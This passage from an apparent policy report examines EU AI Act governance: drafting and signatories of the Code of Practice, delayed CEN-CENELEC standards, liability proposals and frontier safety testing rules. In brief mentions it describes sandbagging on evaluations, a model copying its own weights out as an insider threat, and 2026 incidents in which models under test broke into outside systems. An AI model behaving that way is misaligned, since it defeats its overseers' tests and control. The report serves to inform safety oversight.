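- The third, on 11 March 2025, was shorter and more orderly. It had two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and 16 more for developers of the most advanced ones.
- The final code, on 10 July, had three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter had ten commitments.

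The drafters cut the safety commitments from 16 to ten partly by merging some, so the lower number isn't good evidence that the code became weaker. The change in the list of risks mattered more. Early drafts required developers of the most advanced models to assess risks including large-scale discrimination. The third draft required them to assess only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. It left discrimination and several other risks to the developer's judgement. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the Commission. As a compromise, the final version kept the short list but also requires developers to look for other severe risks, including risks to fundamental rights, though they have a good deal of say in which ones they identify.

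The code was about ten weeks late. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) gives the original deadline as 2 May, the date set in the Act. Companies therefore had the final text for just over three weeks before the duties it was supposed to explain took effect.

### Who signed the code

Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, but a company that refuses has the same duties.

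Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. The last objection is the most serious, because a code that explains a law should not add to it. But the Act's duties on severe risk are very general, so almost any concrete measure could look like an addition.

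xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions in particular "overreach", a charge that TechInformed also reported. The company must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice was possible because the drafters had written the chapters separately. This let xAI accept the safety rules without the copyright rules, but it also weakened the code as a single bargain in which each signatory accepts some things it dislikes.

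TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed, and none appears on the later official list. By September 2026 that list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Some small firms had disappeared from it, including Accexible, which was still listed in April 2026. The large developers that signed in 2025 all remained, and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, had joined. The fall in signatories is therefore weak evidence about support for the code among the companies whose models matter most for safety.

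### Complaints about unequal access

Civil society groups complained that AI companies had better access to the drafters. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, published an investigation of the drafting. They objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings where they typed questions and voted for the ones they wanted answered.

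The Commission had said from the start that developers would have these workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to give all participants the minutes. This is a reasonable case for hearing more from developers, who know whether a test is practical, but a weaker case for hearing from them separately. A researcher who reads in the minutes that a company called a test impossible can object in writing, but only after the drafters have heard the claim unchallenged.

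Some complaints came from industry as well. In July 2025 a coalition of organisations representing authors, musicians, film producers and publishers said that the drafters had failed to address its main concerns despite its detailed contributions, and that the result benefited only AI developers. These are businesses too, and many have a direct financial interest in the copyright chapter. Meta and Google, by contrast, complained mostly about the contents of the drafts, which suggests that the drafters heard them and sometimes overruled them.

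Shortly before the code was published, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati argued in Tech Policy Press (30 June 2025) that American firms were weakening it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a month later the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation was too strong, since Meta did not sign. The companies were under pressure, but most of it came from the Act.

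It is hard to measure how much any group changed the text. Drafters may soften a clause because a company lobbied against it or because a company correctly pointed out that it would not work, and the drafts look the same in both cases. The drafters could have made the difference clearer by publishing their reasons for accepting or rejecting the main proposals, but they did not have time.

### Formal standards work: CEN and CENELEC

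CEN and CENELEC are the European bodies that coordinate national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the work mostly concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Code of Practice covers frontier models for now, but standards are likely to take over some of its role later.

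The Commission sends a formal request describing the standard it needs. National standards bodies nominate experts, who write a draft in working groups. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which the national bodies gather comments in their own countries and vote. The committee works through the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

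Under the AI Act, a published standard has no special effect until the European Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows the listed standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

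The standards are very late. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reported that the two bodies missed a deadline in the autumn of 2025 and set a new target of the end of 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the complexity of the subject and the standards bodies' limited resources. He adds that JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, so agreement takes a long time, and that the Act contains requirements no existing international standard covers, so the committee had less to copy.

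In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also shortened the procedure so that a draft with enough support at the public enquiry could skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their worry is understandable, because an expert who loses an argument in a small group has fewer chances to reopen it, and the final vote is where a country can reject a text whose problems the committee never resolved.

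The first drafts have since gone out for public comment. In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first standards to be finished that year, after which it would review them. Even if CEN and CENELEC meet their target, the standards are unlikely to have legal effect before 2027.

Access has also been a problem. According to an article for the AI Standards Hub, until the first drafts came out, understanding the work clearly required insider access to meetings or piecing it together from minutes and draft programmes. This is awkward for small companies that will have to follow the standards but have nobody on the committee. Most experts' employers pay for their time, which favours large companies and consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for large companies or consultancies.

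The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, reports that a complainant asked the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts. The Commission replied in writing on 8 January 2025 and met the complainant's representatives a week later. It has not changed who sits on the committee, and it has limited power to do more because national bodies choose the experts.

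### How the design of the talks affects the text

The three procedures differ in who takes part, who writes, and what happens when people disagree.

| | NIST framework | Code of Practice | AI Act standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, through comments and workshops | Nearly 1,000 participants; developers also had separate workshops | Experts nominated by national bodies; the public can comment on drafts |
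| Who holds the pen | NIST staff | 13 independent experts | Committee working groups |
| Who settles disagreement | NIST | The experts; the Commission and member states then judge whether the code is adequate | The committee, then national bodies by vote |
| What happens if talks fail | No framework | The Act's duties still apply, and the Commission may write common rules | Companies lose an easy way to show compliance, and the Commission may write its own specifications |
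| Who updates the text | NIST, sometimes on White House instructions | The AI Office organises a review | The committee, followed by a new Commission check |
| Time taken | 18 months | About nine months from the opening meeting | More than three years from the first request |

Inviting more people makes a text more legitimate, but it doesn't give them all equal influence. A thousand people cannot negotiate a sentence together, so the detailed discussion moves to smaller meetings, and access to those meetings matters more than the number of people invited. Longer comment periods would help groups with few staff, but they would also slow the work down. The Code of Practice was finished in nine months partly because people had only two weeks to read the first draft.

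Having independent experts write the text solves part of the problem with rule by consent. A company that dislikes a clause cannot delete it and must either persuade the experts or refuse to sign. This is probably one reason the Code of Practice is far more detailed than the Joint Commitment. The weakness is that nobody elected the experts, so their authority depends on a fair procedure and on the Commission and member states checking the result.

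NIST avoided many disagreements by letting each user of its framework decide what level of risk to accept. This is why a bankers' association and a software association could both defend the framework in 2026. The drafters of the code and the standards can leave less open, since a company needs to know what will satisfy a regulator. But a slower or more formal procedure does not guarantee a precise text. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that both the code and the standards leave developers considerable discretion over how they comply.

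Companies have less reason to hold out against an agreement when they expect legislation. A company that dislikes the draft can stall if there will be no rule without an agreement, but if a binding rule will take effect on a fixed date anyway, stalling leaves the company with the duty and no agreed way to meet it. The EU's rules for AI models had such a date. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause, and within a month most of the leading Western developers had signed the code. Google signed while saying that it still feared the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. Its statement suggests that approval was not the only motive for signing, though some companies may have signed simply because they found the final text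 tolerable.

The threat was much less credible for high-risk systems, because the law's timetable came to depend on the standards. As the standards slipped, companies argued that it was unfair to enforce duties that nobody had yet explained. Chamber of Progress, an American technology trade group, asked lawmakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves", IAPP reported. Lawmakers accepted the argument, which had force because a small manufacturer cannot follow a standard that does not exist. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. But if late standards postpone the law, companies that oppose it have a reason to want delay, and companies supply many of the people who write the standards. This is a poor incentive even if nobody delayed on purpose. A government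 can reduce the problem by preparing its own fallback rules early, so that the law can start on time even if the standards are not ready.

Updating a text raises the same questions about who takes part. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code, particularly as standards emerge. Signatories already meet the Office in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the code consistently. The taskforce is a sensible place to find out that a measure is unclear. But deciding what a measure means can change its effect as much as redrafting it would, and the civil society groups that commented on the drafts are not signatories.

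## What do companies gain by taking part, and what does it cost them?

Companies gain most from a safety framework when following it brings a legal benefit. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Joint Commitment offers no such benefit, so its signatories must hope for indirect ones, such as customers' trust, some protection from less careful rivals, or influence over later laws. There is less evidence for these. The main burdens are staff time, slower releases, disclosure and the legal risk of public promises. They are greatest for companies that don't already have large safety teams.

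### Legal certainty under the AI Act

A company has legal certainty when it can tell in advance whether its plans will satisfy the law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models leave much of this uncertain. For example, a developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer could write 20 pages or 200 and still not know whether a regulator would accept them.

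The Code of Practice reduces this doubt by setting out suitable measures in advance. Article 53(4) allows developers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Article 55(2) applies the same rule to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, according to the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu. On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed that the code was adequate for both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

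Signing also spares a company extra work, which is much of the benefit. The European Commission says it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code. A developer that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

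A company that signs the code can still break the Act and be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC are writing, give stronger protection. Under Article 40(1), a company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. This moves the burden of proof to public authorities. The European Commission describes this benefit as unique to harmonised standards, so the code does not provide it. Article 41 gives the same presumption to companies that follow common specifications, which the Commission can write itself, according to Springlex (2024).

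Suppose the Commission doubts that a developer has tested its model properly. The developer's position depends on which route it chose:

| Route | Articles of the AI Act | What happens when the Commission has doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own method | 53(4) and 55(2) | The developer must explain why its testing is adequate |
| Code of Practice | 53(4) and 55(2) | The developer can point to the code's measures and show that it carried them out, but has no presumption in its favour |
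| Harmonised standard | 40(1) | The Commission must show that the testing falls short of the Act |

Frontier developers have so far been unable to rely on the presumption. In May 2026 the standards in preparation covered only high-risk systems. The Commission had earlier put off standards for general-purpose models to test the code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

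American law offers less certainty. Mueller and Yoo point out that a company accused of negligence can use its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it took reasonable care. The court doesn't have to agree, and might decide the standard itself was too weak.

The legal benefits of signing the EU code are clearly stated, but their practical value is harder to judge. The claim that signatories face less paperwork comes from the Commission, which wants companies to sign. Google signed the code despite having criticised it, and xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the rest, which suggests that both saw some value in signing. Signing is also a small commitment, because a company can withdraw at any time and can decide whether to sign an updated version.

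### Dean Ball's proposal: certification in exchange for liability protection

The EU's arrangements concern what a company must show a regulator. In the United States, a developer may worry more about a lawsuit from someone whom a user has harmed with its model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to protect developers from these lawsuits if they accept private oversight. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wrote the paper while working with three American organisations, including Fathom and the Mercatus Center. His scheme would work as follows:

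1. A legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of industry.
2. Each developer decides whether to join a licensed body. The body publishes standards for safety and security and audits the developer against them once a year.
3. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, over harm that other people cause by misusing its model.
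4. A developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can also withdraw the protection if the developer breaks its standards.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores breaches. Every developer that the body had certified then loses its protection.

If a thief used a certified model to write malicious software and emptied a shop's bank account, the shop could sue the thief, but it could sue the developer only if it could show something like gross negligence. If the model instead escaped from the developer's own tests and emptied the account by itself, the shop could sue the developer as before. So the protection would not have covered the 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems.

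Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like the telephone, and that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Without a law, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first standards, one case at a time. Victims would also have a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if another company was more to blame.

Ball discusses several weaknesses himself. Developers might all choose the most lenient body, so he wants the loss of a body's licence to affect every company it certified. He calls this a blunt instrument. It would punish a careful developer for another company's accident, and if one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might be afraid to act. He also expects the private bodies to recruit some staff from AI companies, so he suggests limiting how many they hire and requiring those hires to sell their shares.

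The comparison with telephones is limited because many of the industries with this protection are, as Ball concedes, among the most heavily regulated in America. Their history supports protecting AI developers in return for binding regulation more than it supports a scheme that developers can decline to join. Ball's plan also has no fund for victims, who might be left with a claim against a thief they cannot find. Yearly audits are also slow for models that, by Ball's account, developers update almost weekly, although a private body could add continuous monitoring.

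Ball offers a milder version that would partly answer the objection about victims. Full protection could apply only up to a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. But weaker protection gives companies less reason to join. The protection's value also depends on how often courts would otherwise hold developers responsible for misuse, which is still uncertain.

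### One set of rules in place of many

A company that sells its models worldwide would rather write one safety framework than a different one for each government. Much of the work should carry over, since the frameworks CSIS compared share the same basic measures, but details can still differ enough to create extra work. Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, but the European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. A company that already has an ISO certificate may need more work to meet the new standard.

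A voluntary framework also cannot replace similar laws. A company that signed the Joint Commitment must still follow California's S.B. 53, for example, unless Congress overrides the state law. Ball designed the private bodies in his proposal so that several states could recognise the same certificate. He would still prefer a federal law because, without one, a developer could have liability protection in some states but not others.

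### Protection from less careful rivals

Careful testing takes time, and a developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that does not. Companies might therefore accept a shared rule that they would not follow alone. A simple game with invented payoffs shows why. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast, and a higher number means a better overall result for that developer.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
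|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | Developer 6, rival 6 | Developer 2, rival 8 |
| **Developer is fast** | Developer 8, rival 2 | Developer 4, rival 4 |

If the rival is careful, the developer gets 8 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it gets 4 by being fast and 2 by being careful. Being fast is better by 2 in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both choose to be fast and get 4 each. They would each get 6 if both were careful.

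A framework can change the result by penalising speed, rewarding care, or both. Let *p* be the chance of catching a fast developer, *F* the penalty and *R* the reward for care. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*. Being careful is then the better choice against a careful rival if 6 + *R* is more than 8 − *pF*, and against a fast rival if 2 + *R* is more than 4 − *pF*. Both conditions come to the same thing:

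*pF* + *R* > 2

With a 25% chance of detection and no reward, the penalty must be more than 8, which is the most a fast developer can gain. Raising the chance of detection to 50% lowers the penalty needed to just over 4, as does adding a reward of 1 while keeping the chance at 25%.

Now suppose that the rival stays outside the framework, with no penalty or reward. It will still go fast. A developer inside the framework does better by being careful as long as the condition holds, but it now gets only 2 + *R*, while the rival gets 8. If the developer can escape the penalty by leaving, the penalty no longer deters it from going fast. It could leave, go fast and get 4, so it will stay and be careful only if the reward alone is more than 2. The same is true when both developers have joined, since one that leaves and goes fast gets 8 instead of 6 + *R*.

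This is a serious weakness of the Joint Commitment, which has no penalties and does not bind developers that never signed. A signatory can withdraw from the EU's code, but the AI Act's duties and penalties still apply to it, and to rivals that never signed if they offer their models in the EU.

The game leaves out a lot. A fast developer that causes a disaster may lose customers, so the payoff of 8 could be too high. Two companies that compete on every release can also respond to each other's behaviour over time, which may make care easier to sustain. The game assumes that speed benefits a company, so it can illustrate what a framework would have to achieve if that is true, but it is not evidence for the assumption.

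Anthropic and OpenAI supported tougher measures in September 2026, which is some indirect evidence that companies worry about this. A developer in the game would want a binding rule because it restrains rivals too. But a large company might also call for one to burden smaller competitors, so we can't infer the motive from the support alone.

### Trust from customers, insurers and public buyers

Most customers cannot inspect a frontier model, so they may rely on a certificate or a signature. Ball expects this to matter most to developers that sell to companies in regulated industries. He thinks a government-backed certificate could be worth more to a developer than avoiding an ordinary fine. That is a plausible prediction about his own scheme, but he does not measure how much more customers would buy or pay.

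Insurers could reward safety more directly. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises an October 2024 discussion held by RAND, an American research organisation. Panellists said that insurers could set prices to encourage careful risk management and could require policyholders to document, test and monitor their AI systems. A developer with good records might then pay less for cover. The panel, which included a vice president of an insurers' trade association, described what insurers can do but did not show that discounts had reduced accidents. To set a fair discount, an insurer would need to know whether companies in a framework cause fewer losses.

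As buyers, governments can make taking part in a framework a condition of a contract. This would give companies a clear reason to join, but the condition must be something the buyer can check. A signature on the Joint Commitment would not be enough, so a government department would also have to ask for the audit report.

### Influence over later rules

Mueller and Yoo argue that the threat of regulation, which probably helped bring companies into the EU code, can also push them to adopt demanding standards on their own. They cite a 2000 study of corporate environmentalism by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, which found evidence for this.

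Companies that join a framework can also help decide what its rules mean. At the third meeting of the EU code's taskforce, signatories discussed how developers should forecast the risks of future models, including when a model might pass the highest risk level, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. A company at the meeting can explain which forecasts it can make and which would be guesswork. A company that refused to sign may still have to follow the resulting approach if the Commission comes to treat it as the normal way to comply with the Act.

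This gives signatories access, but it doesn't guarantee they will get what they want. The Commission still enforces the Act and can reject an interpretation it finds too generous.

### What taking part costs

Taking part requires engineers, security staff and lawyers to write the company's safety framework, run the tests, keep the documents up to date and answer auditors' questions. A fair estimate of the cost would count only the work that the company would not have done anyway. That may be a small share of the work for a company such as Anthropic that already had its own framework, but it might be almost all of it for a new developer.

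The AI Office made the EU code easier to adopt at first. It said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to put every measure in place, and gave cybersecurity as an example.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A 30-day government test may delay a launch by less than 30 days, because the company can prepare its marketing and computing capacity during the test. The delay becomes expensive when the test finds a problem, which is also when the test is most useful. Ball writes that "every month matters" in AI development, and a developer that believes this will consider even a short delay a serious loss.

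Disclosing information to regulators can also help rivals, because documents about a model's training and testing may contain trade secrets, although the AI Act requires authorities to keep these confidential. A company that refuses to sign the EU code still faces this risk, since the AI Office may ask it for more information than it asks of signatories.

Public promises also create legal risk. Mueller and Yoo note that the FTC has already brought cases over false claims about AI products. AI Central reports that on 30 September 2026 the FTC disclosed an investigation of several AI companies' disclosure and containment practices. The investigation had begun weeks earlier, so it was not about promises in the Joint Commitment. But the agency also planned to demand testimony from METR, which had examined some of the incidents, so an outside evaluator that a company invites in may later have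 to testify about what it saw. The legal risk of public promises also gives companies a bad incentive to keep them vague, because vague promises are harder to break.

### Do the rules favour large developers?

Critics say that large AI developers support safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. The argument is strongest for fixed costs, which are not much lower for small companies. In a hypothetical example, a safety programme that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million.

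Large companies can also shape the rules to widen this gap. Mueller and Yoo warn that a large firm, which often has staff who work only on standards, may try to design a standard that raises smaller rivals' costs. AI Central makes this charge against the Joint Commitment, calling the companies' safety campaign regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. It also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors.

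Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also face a problem that money cannot solve. They often cannot monitor how people use a model running on someone else's computer, and users can remove its safeguards. Ball points out that the developer of a closed model can always do more to keep it safe. If a court used closed models as its benchmark for reasonable care, an open-weight developer might be liable however careful it had been. This puts open-weight developers at a competitive disadvantage, but it also reflects a real difference in risk. A rule that ignored that difference to protect them could leave the public less safe.

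Size thresholds reduce the burden on small developers. However, a threshold based on computing power can catch more small companies as computing becomes cheaper, and Ball notes that such thresholds would have missed some advanced "reasoning" models. He prefers rules that apply to frontier companies as a whole. A revenue threshold protects small firms better, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

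Tiered duties are more flexible because they vary with the model. Under the AI Act, the code's safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Developers of open-source models are also exempt from some documentation duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so a leading open-weight developer still has to do most of what developers of closed models do. Ball's scheme could go further by letting a private body write standards for open models.

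Open membership alone would help less than paying for small companies and civil society groups to take part in the talks. Any provider of general-purpose models can sign the EU's code, and the European Commission lists small companies such as Pleias alongside Google and Microsoft. But most small signatories need to follow only the chapters on transparency and copyright, so their signatures do not show that they could afford to comply with the safety chapter.

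The charge is partly convincing when applied to the Joint Commitment, but large companies do not always favour safety rules. Meta, for example, refused to sign the EU code. Large companies' interests also differ. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has little reason to want fewer of them. Clear standards can also help small companies. Mueller and Yoo argue that vague rules hurt small companies most because they cannot hire experts to work out what a regulator wants. A rule's effect on competition therefore depends on its details, and a rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

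### When safety cooperation raises antitrust problems

Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, so the legal risk of a safety agreement between competing AI developers depends on what they agree to do. Companies that share a method for detecting attempts to make a biological weapon can each still decide what to sell and when. An agreement that nobody will release a more powerful model for six months is riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

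Such an agreement can be illegal even if its purpose is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could run into a similar problem if they agreed not to go beyond a minimum safety standard, since that would remove a reason to improve. An agreement that everyone will run certain tests still leaves each company free to do more.

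Companies face less antitrust risk when they share safety information through an intermediary. Ball thinks developers are unlikely to exchange sensitive safety information directly because they fear antitrust investigations, so a government or private body should handle the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum already does some of this work and announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. An intermediary can remove prices and launch dates before passing on a warning about a dangerous ability, but it cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful.

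The 2004 statute shields standards bodies from the harshest antitrust liability, but not the companies that take part in them. The regular meetings of the Joint Commitment's signatories would also have trouble qualifying for this protection, because the process is not open or balanced.

Agreements on the pace of development are the hardest case. Anthropic could slow down alone without an antitrust problem, but in the game above it would get the worst payoff. An agreement among all the leading developers would remove that disadvantage but carry the greatest antitrust risk. Congress could solve the problem by setting the limit itself or by passing an exemption for certain safety agreements. The President can't do either by signing a voluntary text, so even if his administration chose not to bring a case, state attorneys general and private companies could still sue.

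## What does a company have to do to put a framework into practice?

To put a safety framework into practice, a company identifies the severe harms its model could cause and decides in advance how much risk is too much. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, protects the weights from theft and decides whether to release the model. After release, it monitors use and reports serious incidents. Throughout the process, it needs named people responsible for each task.

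The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives the most detailed instructions for this work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Joint Commitment covers some of the same topics in a single page.

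A company that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts by writing its framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model of this kind, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company then reassesses the framework at least once a year, checking whether the measures are still adequate and whether staff have followed them.

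### Identifying risks and setting thresholds

Every signatory must assess the Code's four listed risks, which include cyberattacks and loss of control, and look for others in sources such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. For each risk, it writes scenarios, or accounts of how the harm could happen. A cyber scenario could begin with a criminal gang that has little technical skill and end with a hospital that cannot access its patients' records. Testers use the scenarios to decide what to measure. If the gang's main difficulty is getting into the hospital's network, a test of whether the model can write malicious code will not measure the help the gang needs most.

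The company then sets its capability thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. For the four listed risks, the tiers must describe what a model can do, be measurable and include at least one that the current model has not reached, so that the company plans for a more dangerous model than the one it has. The company must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

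The Code doesn't specify which abilities belong in a tier or how much risk is acceptable. METR has published a template with a sample cyber tier for models that can carry out attacks of a given sophistication on their own. Developers can change the template's wording because the Code doesn't prescribe any.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard for these tiers. They favoured numerical tiers, which make clear the link between a dangerous ability and the expected harm, and recommended systematic qualitative analysis where numbers are not possible. The nuclear and aviation industries already work this way, but they have decades of failure records. AI developers have very few, so a precise estimate of the harm from a new model could be mostly guesswork. Under the Code, a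 company may use either approach, either calling a risk "moderate" or estimating its probability and its cost in euros.

The Joint Commitment names areas for companies to monitor but requires no scenarios or thresholds, so each company decides for itself which results are cause for concern.

### Testing during training and before release

Signatories of the Code test a model repeatedly while they develop it. They choose trigger points, such as a date or an amount of computing power used, and run quick, often automated tests at each one. They do the full assessment before they put the model on the market.

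A low score in that assessment means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. The Code therefore requires them to at least match the skill and tools of the people who might misuse the model. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test. Testers need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, as well as enough computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

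Independent outside evaluators must test the model too. The Code waives this requirement if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Joint Commitment covers monitoring during training and deployment but does not require any particular test before release.

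### Safeguards and the security of weights

The Code gives examples of safeguards but doesn't require any particular one. A company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, block harmful answers or limit access to approved users. The safeguards it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, and testers have to check this by trying to get around them themselves.

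These safeguards are of little use against someone who steals the weights, since a thief can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The company must therefore set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, these include insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Under the Code, possible insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own weights out of the company.

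The company must keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights, check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them and review access at least every six months. It may use other measures that achieve the same aim. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, and it ends when the company publishes the weights.

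The largest gap here concerns foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. The Code requires companies to consider "other expected threat actors", but a company has some room to decide whether it expects a government to attack it. None of the Joint Commitment's four layers mentions protecting model weights, although the 2023 White House commitments did.

### Deciding on release and monitoring use

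A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risks are too high, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report gives the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge the results themselves. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The company does not have to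 wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

After release, the company collects information on how people use the model and gives a suitable number of outside researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must usually update the report on its most capable models every six months, and it must reassess a model before releasing a change that undermines the reasoning behind the original assessment.

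The Joint Commitment requires companies to fix the problems they find, but not before they release a model, so a company could launch one with a known weakness and fix it months later.

### Reporting incidents

The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code gives four deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

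- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company sends further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. It can report a suspected link without admitting that it did anything wrong. The deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a developer that monitors its model badly may report later than a careful one and still meet them. To prevent this, the Code requires companies to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media.

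Under the Joint Commitment, the reports go to the company's own board committee. No layer requires the company to tell a government or the people affected.

### Assigning responsibility

The Code divides responsibility for severe risks among four groups. A board committee oversees how the company manages these risks. Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own teams create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This executive must not run research or products. Internal auditors check the arrangements and report to the board. A company that follows this model closely is presumed to meet the duty, but it may organise itself differently. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

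The Joint Commitment comes closest to the Code on this step. It includes an outside check on the controls in every case, which is firmer than the Code's call for outside assurance of a company's risk management "as appropriate". But the Joint Commitment does not keep the internal team separate from the executives responsible for the product.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Northmoor plans to release a model called N4 in six weeks. Under its framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it can break into a copy of a well-defended company network without human help in 20% of attempts. As a safety margin, Northmoor treats a model as having reached the threshold once it succeeds in 10% of attempts.

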